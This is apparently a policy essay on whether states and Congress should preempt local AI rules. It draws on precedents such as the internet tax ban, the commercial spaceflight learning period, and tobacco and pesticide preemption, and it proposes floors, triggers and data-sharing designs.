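Bullock adds that the federal government can do things no state can. Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. CAISI could set licensing standards for auditors and revoke the licenses of those who broke them. He also warns that without a statute the executive branch will improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice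 this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone, and there was no established procedure for contesting the decision.

These are strong arguments for a federal law, but not all of them require overriding state laws. For example, CAISI could license auditors while Illinois kept its own law. An override is needed only if state rules conflict or become too numerous to follow, and there has been little sign of either on frontier safety. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. Companies with billions of dollars in revenue can manage the differences, such as how long they have to report an incident. The burden could grow, because states consider hundreds of AI bills a year, but most of those concern uses of AI that the narrower federal bills would leave to the states.

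State officials reply that they act when Congress does not. The attorneys general pointed out in 2025 that states had already passed laws on deepfakes, deceptive political material and automated rent-setting. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn what is now a floor into a federal ceiling. The federal frontier proposals support the officials' claim, since Congress took some of the June draft's language almost word for word from SB 53, a state law that would not exist if an override had taken effect in 2024.

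States that preempt their own cities are in an awkward position when they oppose federal preemption. City officials make the same argument as states, that they act first and know local conditions, and legislatures in Texas and elsewhere have rejected it. The case for treating states and cities differently is stronger for frontier models than for uses of AI, because few cities could inspect a training run, while several states have at least created offices to receive reports about one. For a chatbot in a school or software in a nursing home, the argument states make against Congress works about as well for cities against states.

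Pesticide law is a possible model for dividing authority, with uniform federal labels and state rules on use. The Obernolte-Trahan draft made a similar distinction between AI development and deployment. This distinction is harder to maintain for AI, because a company often fixes a problem with use by changing the model. Pesticide law also shows a drawback of depending on one regulator. After the *Durnell* decision, people who think the EPA has misjudged a product have few options outside the agency.

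### A three-year tax ban that became permanent

The sunset in the June draft was meant to limit the damage if the override proved harmful, since the override would end without a repeal vote. Supporters of federal preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium. The center objects that the 1998 act was far narrower because it had explicit guidelines and covered only taxation, which is a well-defined subject. The act also had a sunset clause, but Congress repeatedly postponed the expiration date.

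The act barred state and local taxes on internet access, as well as taxes that discriminated against online commerce. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress intended the ban to last three years while a commission studied the subject.

| Congress acted in | Ban then ran until |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 |
| November 2001 | November 2003 |
| December 2004 | November 2007 |
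| October 2007 | November 2014 |
| September 2014 | December 2014 |
| December 2014 | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | December 2015 |
| December 2015, after extensions of a few days | October 2016 |
| February 2016 | Permanent |

The ban on taxing internet access lapsed for 13 months from November 2003, and the 2004 law covered the gap retroactively. Congress extended the ban in 2014 and 2015 through large spending bills needed to keep the government open. It then made the ban permanent in one section of a trade enforcement law, which the Senate approved 75 to 20. That section also ended the exemption for the seven states that still taxed access, effective in mid-2020.

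Congress learned a good deal in those years, but little of it affected the outcome. The study commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. About a quarter of American households were online in 1998 and about three-quarters by 2015, so there was much less reason for the original worry that taxes would stifle a new industry. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, compared households in states with and without the tax. It found no statistically significant effect on broadband purchases at the usual 5 percent level, and a possible weak effect at the 10 percent level.

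That comparison was possible only because the act let some states keep their taxes. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended existing AI laws too, so there would have been no states with AI rules to compare with states without them.

The tax ban is poor evidence of lock-in. Voters dislike paying tax on their internet bill, so legislators may have kept the ban simply because it was popular, and states could make up the lost revenue in other ways. The ban is better evidence that a temporary override can outlast its planned term. Congress described it as a three-year pause, but it was still in force 17 years later, when Congress removed the end date.

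### The learning period for spaceflight

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is a closer parallel on safety. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the design or operation of private spacecraft to protect the people on board, who would fly at their own risk after receiving written warnings. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a design feature or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on a flight, or had nearly done so. The industry calls this the "learning period" because companies were to gain experience before regulators wrote rules. The act restrains a federal agency instead of the states, but the reasoning is the same.

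| Congress acted in | Learning period then ran until | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 | A private craft had reached space with a pilot |
| February 2012 | October 2015 | No US company had yet flown paying passengers to space |
| September 2015 | April 2016 | A test flight had killed a co-pilot |
| November 2015 | October 2023 | Crash investigators had published their findings |
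| September 2023 | January 2024 | Passenger flights had begun, and a review had advised ending the period |
| December 2023 | March 2024 | No important change |
| March 2024 | May 2024 | No important change |
| May 2024 | January 2028 | No passenger had died |

The first eight years produced almost no experience to learn from, because the passenger flights that companies had expected did not happen. Congress responded by extending the period, which is reasonable if its purpose is to collect evidence, but this also made the lack of evidence a reason to keep waiting.

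In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California during a test flight, killing its co-pilot, Michael Alsbury. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early, and faulted the builder for not protecting the craft against a single human error. Virgin Galactic added a device to prevent the mistake, but the FAA wrote no general rule. Four months after the board reported its findings, Congress extended the learning period by almost eight years.

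Regular passenger flights began in 2021. In 2023 the research organization RAND, in an independent review required by Congress, recommended letting the period expire so the FAA could begin developing rules. Congress extended it four more times. Its decision may turn out to be right, because no passenger had died by then and early rules might have frozen designs that later improved. The passengers are also few and know they are taking a risk, whereas people affected by an AI system often have not chosen it, and some do not know about it.

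### What a sunset would do for AI

A sunset makes it easier to end an override because supporters have to win a vote to keep it. In both federal cases they won repeatedly, usually by adding an extension to a larger bill. Opposing those bills would have meant voting against funding the government or the FAA. Two cases are too few to show how often sunsets fail. Rhode Island's and Montana's bans on local smoking rules did end on schedule, along with the temporary business exemptions they protected.

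An AI override would probably attract at least as much lobbying as the internet tax ban, but it would also face more determined opponents than a ban on an unpopular tax did, including attorneys general and governors of both parties. The June draft would also make it easier for Congress to let the override lapse, because the federal duties would stay in place and federal incident reports would provide evidence that the spaceflight law did not require in its early years. Congress could learn from those reports how often things went wrong under the federal rules, but not whether a stricter state rule would have worked better, unless it let some states keep theirs, as it did with the internet tax.

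Three years may also be a long time for this technology. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, might arrive in 2027. A three-year override enacted in early 2027 would prevent states from writing new rules on model development until early 2030.

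## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four questions help tell a locked-in law from a stable one, and the table gives the answers for each technology. The dates are approximate because most rows cover several states.

| Subject | When local governments lost power | When harm became evident | Who could still act | Did local power return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1982 onward, mostly by 1996 | 1986, with the Surgeon General's report | State legislatures, employers | In 11 states, 2002–2009 |
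| Pesticides | Mostly after 1991 | 1960s in general; from about 2000 for some products | EPA, states, juries (less since 2026) | No |
| Municipal broadband | From 1997 (Missouri) to 2011 (North Carolina) | Gradually; widely felt in 2020 | Private companies, cooperatives, federal grants | At least partly in four states, 2021–2024 |
| Ride-hailing | 2013–2018 | Low pay by 2014; traffic and assault data in 2019 | State legislatures, courts | Not in Texas |
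| Driverless cars | Texas in 2017; about 17 states by 2023 | 2018–2025, incident by incident | State agencies, federal recalls | Not in Texas, which empowered a state agency in 2025 |
| Cryptocurrency mines, Arkansas | August 2023 | The same summer | Neighbors' lawsuits, general noise limits | Mostly, in May 2024 |
| Computing in general, Montana | 2025, unless a city can prove need | Noise and power use by 2021; unknown for most AI uses | Legislature from January 2027, juries | Unsettled, with a lawsuit pending |
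| Most uses of AI, Texas | January 2026 | Still emerging | Attorney general, legislature from January 2027 | No |
| Catastrophic AI risk, California | 2025 | No such catastrophe yet | State agencies, Congress | No |

Whether a legislature knew of the harm when it preempted local rules does not predict whether local power returned. Most legislatures that preempted local smoking rules knew smoking was dangerous, and 11 states still gave the power back. Texas preempted local rules on driverless cars before anyone there could know much about the cars, and its cities have not regained the power to regulate them.

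Local governments regained power soonest where residents could perceive the harm and trace it to one source, as with noise from the Arkansas mines. They also regained it where the state was ready to regulate the subject itself, as with smoking. Preemption laws have mostly stayed where the harm was disputed, thinly spread or recorded only in company files, as with pesticides and ride-hailing. The cases in the table are ones that reporters, courts or researchers noticed. Preemption laws that cause no trouble leave little record, so the table probably makes preemption look worse than it is on average.

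### Why the laws last

Most state policies last a long time, whether or not they preempt anything. *How long do policy changes matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, examines more than 800 state policies that were put to close referendums after 1900. It compares measures that barely passed with those that barely failed, since chance largely decides such close votes. Passage raised the probability that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

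Fading attention fits his data best. People think about a policy around the time of the vote and then stop, and he found no sign that they change their minds about it or that a policy builds its own support. Measures that drew more news coverage were less likely to last. Referendums differ from preemption statutes, but smaller samples of ordinary legislation showed a similar pattern. By this standard, pesticide preemption's thirty years are ordinary and need no special explanation. Five other causes could still make a preemption law harder to reopen than most laws.

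A ban on local rules also prevents the local experience that might persuade a legislature to lift the ban. Smoking is the best example. Shipan and Volden estimated that, in a state with a legislature as professional as Michigan's, the yearly chance of a statewide smoking law was about 22 percent higher when local laws covered two-thirds of residents than when they covered none. A ban may also reduce local rulemaking on other subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues found that states with a ban on local workplace rules also had fewer new local rules on restaurants and bars, although many of those bans covered restaurants and bars too.

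The pressure valve effect, in which local wins reduce demand for a state law, was stronger where legislators earned less than $22,000 a year, about 60 percent of Shipan and Volden's sample. Texas pays its legislators $7,200, so a Texas city's AI ordinance might have protected that city's residents while making a state law less likely. Shipan and Volden suspected, but did not test, that local laws lead to a state law more often where cities have only limited jurisdiction, as they would over AI, because each win leaves campaigners partly unsatisfied.

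Cities also pass narrower laws after a state ban. In eight of the nine states that preempted local tobacco licensing from 1999 to 2021, some localities still passed licensing laws, largely on vending machines, e-cigarettes or extra penalties. A legislature can learn from cities in other states, as long as enough states still let their cities act.

A company may care more about one rule than any single resident does, and lobbying one capitol costs less than lobbying forty city councils. Ride-hailing is the clearest example, because Uber lobbied in nearly every state. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2025) reports that interest groups often lobby for preemption laws that most residents do not want. *Impeding Innovation*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, traces many such laws to groups like the American Legislative Exchange Council.

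Data centers don't fit this explanation. The companies that build them are among the richest in the world, yet governors have joined cities in restricting them. By September 2026, more people said they would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center. A year earlier, Britschgi recounts in Reason, most of the public had no interest in data centers, and people with an opinion were evenly split. Being organized seems to help an industry most when few others are paying attention, which is consistent with Freitas-Groff's finding.

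Party politics is part of the explanation. Richard Briffault's *Preemption* (2021) dates the recent surge in preemption laws to the Republican takeover of many state governments in 2010, and most of these laws override progressive city rules. If a preemption law lasts because voters keep electing a majority that wants it, the law is stable but not locked in. Support for local control is not limited to one party. By early 2020, about a quarter of American counties had declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries" in protest against state gun laws.

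**Investment made in reliance on the law.** Owners who built under one set of rules have a reason to fight a change, and sometimes a legal claim. Montana's right-to-mine law lets existing cryptocurrency mines keep operating whatever the zoning, and the company that sued Hill County, Texas, demanded compensation for lost purchase rights. The Arkansas legislature changed its mind even though a dozen mines were already running there.

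Colorado is a harder test because oil and gas companies had invested far more there. In 2016 its supreme court struck down two cities' limits on fracking, and in 2019 the legislature gave local governments a role in approving drilling sites. Approval rules mainly affect new sites, so they leave most past investment alone. Legislators could treat data centers the same way. Software needs less protection because a company can change it after release, though retraining a large model is expensive.

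**Legislatures' limited time.** Once a state preempts its cities, only the legislature or a state agency can respond, and some legislatures seldom meet. Texas took eight years to give a state agency any real power over driverless cars. A debate in Congress may slow some states further. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) found that national discussion of a reform made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own. Legislators there may have hoped Congress would act for them. States have not followed that pattern on AI so far, taking up hundreds of AI bills while Congress debated overriding them.

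Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because Arkansas restored its counties' power in a session meant for the budget. Legislators also find time to pass new preemption laws. The Local Solutions Support Center's *Abusive Preemption in 2025 State Legislative Sessions* (2025) counted 685 bills, of which legislators had passed 58 by late May 2025. On workers' rights, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposes these laws, reports that advocates have reversed or resisted preemption only "in a few recent instances." If legislatures add dozens of preemption laws a year and repeal a handful, local power shrinks even though most bills fail.

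Montana's right-to-compute law puts the burden of proof on cities that regulate, and this burden is heaviest when a technology is new. In other states, cities can lose money if they misjudge what state law allows. A 2019 Florida law makes local governments pay damages and costs if a court finds that state law preempts an ordinance. In the four years after Arizona began threatening to withhold state funds from cities, its attorney general opened 13 investigations. Tucson stopped destroying guns that its police had confiscated, and Bisbee repealed its ban on plastic bags.

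This mechanism has the least evidence behind it. No court has yet decided how strict Montana's test is, and Missoula County adopted its data center moratorium despite the act. The mechanism also cannot explain why the older laws lasted, because most pesticide and ride-hailing statutes forbid local rules outright, whatever proof a city offers.

### The case for one rule

Defenders of preemption start with the cost of complying with many rules. Michael Greve, in *Federal Preemption*, also complains in general terms that the strictest state ends up regulating everyone. He objects that more regulation is not automatically better, in response to Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar who sees federalism as a way to empower government at every level.

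Greve was writing about Congress and the states. His argument is strong where a company must sell the same product everywhere, as with a frontier AI model or a pesticide label, but weaker where a rule covers conduct in one place. Uber, for example, followed Houston's fingerprint rule while using its own checks elsewhere.

Another reason for a state rule is that local laws can affect people elsewhere. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon*, a *Cardozo Law Review* article that criticizes the recent wave of preemption, accepts that states can usefully override local laws that harm outsiders or prevent the state from administering a policy uniformly. A county that bars every data center, for example, may push the noise and the demand for water into the next county.

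Housing is the best evidence that local power itself can do harm, because people who would move to a city if it allowed more apartments cannot vote there. Britschgi credits state overrides with more backyard units and with apartments on formerly commercial land, though he says results vary by state. California's 2017 housing law met resistance starting with its first project, at the Vallco mall in Cupertino. According to the American Planning Association (2019), city council members explored ways to shrink the project, and the law's author accused them of planning to violate state law by rezoning the site.

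Small governments also lack expertise, and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-software law suggests that large ones do too. But cities can get expertise from others, as Arkansas counties could by using their association's model noise ordinance. A state could likewise write a recommended AI ordinance and lend its staff to cities that adopt it.

Briffault accepts much of this. He lists harm to outsiders, exclusion and capture by local factions among the costs of local control, and he warns against judging preemption only from a city's point of view. He answers the complaint about a patchwork by arguing that varied rules come with the experimentation that local government is supposed to encourage. He also notes that many recent laws are vacuum preemption. Michigan's 2015 law, which opponents call the "Death Star", keeps cities from regulating wages, leave, scheduling, job applicants'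 background checks and more. Guenthner (2017), in *Reconsidering Home Rule and City-State Preemption in Abandoned Fields of Law*, calls such subjects "abandoned fields".

With other scholars, Briffault helped the National League of Cities write a set of principles that would make the state justify an override. Under them, a state law could preempt a home-rule city only if it met two conditions:

- It is narrowly tailored to a substantial statewide interest, a test adapted from California's supreme court.
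- It is a general law, which must set a rule for the public and not merely restrict local governments. This test comes from Ohio's supreme court.

The principles use the same phrase as Montana's right-to-compute law, "narrowly tailored", but place the burden on the state. Arkansas's 2023 mining act would probably fail this test, because it mostly told local governments what they could not do. California's SB 53 would probably pass, because it imposes duties on developers and preempts local rules only on the subject of those duties. Texas's HB 149 sets some rules for the public, but it overrides local rules on nearly every use of AI, which is hard to call narrow.

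A serious flaw in the general-law condition is that laws that stop cities from blocking apartments could fail it, because they also restrict local governments. In *Canton v. State* (2002), one of the Ohio cases behind the condition, the court struck down a state law that had kept cities from excluding manufactured homes. Briffault acknowledges other problems: "substantial statewide interest" is vague, judges would have great power over state policy, and the test might obstruct solutions to regional problems. No state had adopted the principles when he wrote.

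Briffault's earlier essay, *The Challenge of the New Preemption* (2018), asks whether arguments for local control are just arguments for particular policies. Often they are, as when states that override their own cities object to federal preemption. Briffault still thinks the law should protect some local room to decide local problems, particularly in a polarized country. In early 2020 he saw signs that preemption might be peaking, such as Colorado's 2019 repeal of its ban on local minimum wages, but warned it was too soon to tell. The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Preemption of City Authority in America* (2023) describes preemption as accelerating.

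### Who lives under preemption laws

Pagán and colleagues calculated how many people live in states that preempt local rules on firearms, tobacco, paid sick leave and food. In 2018, about 69 million people, or 21 percent of Americans, lived in states that preempted all four. Another 154 million, or 47 percent, lived in states that preempted three. New York, the only state that preempted none, had about 6 percent of the population.

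The researchers also used classification trees to look for traits that distinguish states with these laws from states without them. This method splits the data at the trait and value that best separate the two groups, then splits each part again the same way. The data had 500 entries, one for each state in each year from 2009 to 2018. For paid sick leave, the first split was at an adult obesity rate of 32.5 percent. Among states above that rate, those with more than about three million people were more likely to preempt.

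Total population appeared in all four trees, and the share of Black residents in three. States with larger Black populations were more likely to preempt local sick leave, which the researchers connect to a history of mostly white southern legislatures overriding local workers' rights laws. But for tobacco, states with smaller Black populations were more likely to preempt. Party control of state government appeared in none of the trees, which is surprising given Briffault's account.

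These patterns warrant caution because the 500 entries describe only 50 states, most of which changed little from year to year. The researchers allowed a branch to be based on as few as ten entries, which could all come from one state over a decade. They did not test whether the trees could predict anything, so the population totals are more reliable than the trees.

The number of states that preempt local rules depends on what counts as preemption. For tobacco in 2018, Pagán and colleagues counted 38 states, including any that limited local power in the field. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, on tobacco rules in Tennessee, puts the number at 23 in March of that year. If any limit counts, Texas, California and Illinois, home to nearly a quarter of Americans, all preempt local AI rules. But only Texas, home to about one American in eleven, has taken away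 local power over most uses of AI.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows what the choice to preempt depends on. Suppose that preemption saves companies an amount *c* each year for *T* years. With probability *p*, the technology turns out to cause harm worth *h* a year. The state deals with a share *s* of that harm, and preemption delays the local response to the rest by *D* years. The savings are *cT*, and the expected cost is *p* × *hD*(1 − *s*). They are equal when:

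break-even *p* = *cT* ÷ (*hD*(1 − *s*))

If the real chance of harm is below this figure, the savings from preemption outweigh the expected harm. In the illustrative example below, which describes no actual law, *c* is 10 and *h* is 100, so a year of harm is ten times as large as a year's savings from preemption.

| Situation | *D* | *s* | Break-even if *T* = 5 | Break-even if *T* = 5 + *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
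| Local power returns slowly, state does nothing | 10 | 0 | 5% | 15% |
| Local power returns quickly, state does nothing | 1 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| Local power returns slowly, state handles most of the harm | 10 | 0.8 | 25% | 75% |

With five years of savings and a ten-year delay, preemption is not worthwhile if the chance of serious harm is above 5 percent. Cutting the delay to one year raises that threshold to 50 percent. If the delay stays at ten years but the state handles four-fifths of the harm, the threshold is 25 percent.

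The last column changes an assumption that makes preemption look too costly. It assumes that a preemption law saves companies money for as long as it is in force, including during the delay, so when harm appears after five years, *T* is 5 plus *D*. Preemption is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below 10 percent, however long the delay, because a year of harm costs ten times what companies save in a year.

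The model's simplifications make preemption look worse than it may be. The model assumes that cities would act immediately and that their rules would work. If local rules prevented only a fifth of the harm, the 5 percent in the first row would rise to 25 percent. The model also ignores the damage that bad local rules can do, as in housing, and any new products that companies develop because they face fewer rules.

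Other omissions bias the model toward preemption. It gives no value to what others would have learned from cities' rules, and it lets savings offset deaths. It also adds up gains and losses across different people, though a company may keep the savings while its customers bear the harm. As Collingridge argued, no one can estimate *p* or *h* well for a new technology. Legislators have much more control over *D* and *s*, because they decide how local power can return and what the state will do in the meantime.

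### Which governments can reach which AI risks

The value of local power also depends on whether a city could do anything useful with it, which for AI varies greatly with the kind of risk.

| Risk | What a city or county can do | What higher governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data center noise, land and water use | A great deal, through zoning and noise limits | States set electricity rates and water law |
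| AI that police and other city departments use | A great deal, as the buyer and user | States can set limits |
| Software for hiring, rent-setting or face recognition | Set rules for local businesses, though enforcing them is hard | Civil-rights, consumer and antitrust law |
| Driverless cars | Manage streets, pickup places and emergency scenes | States issue permits; federal regulators seek recalls |
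| Chatbots that children use | Little, since the company is usually elsewhere | States can regulate the product and sue |
| Training and securing a frontier model | Almost nothing | Audits, incident reports, and federal orders if Congress authorizes them |

Cities can govern AI best where it affects a particular place, a local business or the city's own budget. They have little influence over how a company trains a frontier model, because the company can train it in another state. A rule in one city also would not stop a model released elsewhere from causing harm.

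California therefore took away the power its cities were least able to use, while Texas took away power over hiring, policing and other uses of AI. In the model's terms, Texas combined a low *s* with subjects on which local rules had a fair chance of working. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much harm appears, and the Texas law has been in force for less than a year.

Local officials who cannot fix a problem may still be the first to see it, as Austin's school district was when robotaxis passed its buses. If an AI agent disabled a county hospital's computers, the county would have to treat patients during the failure, and its staff's records could help a state or federal regulator find the cause. The power to require incident reports is therefore useful to local governments even for risks that arise in a distant laboratory.

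### Drafting a law that is easier to reopen

A state that wants uniform rules has options between full local control and a permanent ban on local rules. A legislature writing a law on hiring software, for example, might want such an option if it worries that it may have missed some harm.

A state could make its rule a floor. Every employer would have to follow the state rule, and a city could also require an audit or a notice. This removes the delay in the model, since cities never lose the power to add rules, but it also gives up most of the savings from uniformity. A floor suits rules on local conduct better than rules on a product that companies sell everywhere.

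State legislatures should specify whether a standard is a floor that local governments can exceed, because courts otherwise have to guess. In 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court held that Topeka could raise the minimum age for vaping to 21, although state law set it at 18. That year, a Michigan appeals court held that a county could not raise the age for tobacco sales. The National League of Cities' principles would treat every state standard as a floor unless the state clearly provided otherwise.

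A legislature that does want a ceiling could provide that the override begins only once a state standard is in force. This condition would close the gap in timing that weakens Illinois's frontier AI law, and companies would still get uniform rules once the state had acted. An override that began at enactment could displace local rules while no state standard applied. Arkansas, for example, enacted a permit system for cryptocurrency mines that a federal judge then blocked. The override should also end if the state stops enforcing its standard, though a city might have to prove that in court.

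**Incident triggers** would return local power, or let a state agency act, after a defined event. The federal spaceflight law works somewhat like this for dangerous design features. A trigger keeps uniform rules in place until the event occurs, and it doesn't depend on the legislature to notice a problem. But someone must count the incidents, and companies will argue over the definition. The Austin school bus violations would not have set off a trigger that required an injury. No single event would reveal a hiring program that rejects slightly too many older applicants, so a hiring law would need a statistical trigger, such as a gap in selection rates that lasts for two years.

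Triggers therefore depend on data sharing. A state could require companies to report to a public agency and give cities access to the records from their own area, with personal details removed. Chicago and New York City get ride-hailing records this way. Sharing data costs companies less than following a second set of rules would, and it leaves the state in charge. Access to the data doesn't by itself give a city power to act, but the city can use the data as evidence before the legislature, and researchers can use it to check whether the state's rule works.

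These provisions can be combined. The hiring law could bar local audits only while a state audit rule is in force, require audit results to be published by county, and let cities set stricter rules if the gap in selection rates passes a stated threshold. A sunset clause could be a backstop, although Congress's repeated extensions suggest that legislators should not rely on one alone. Employers would have one rule to follow unless the gap passed the threshold or the state rule lapsed, and in either case cities could act without first winning a repeal vote.
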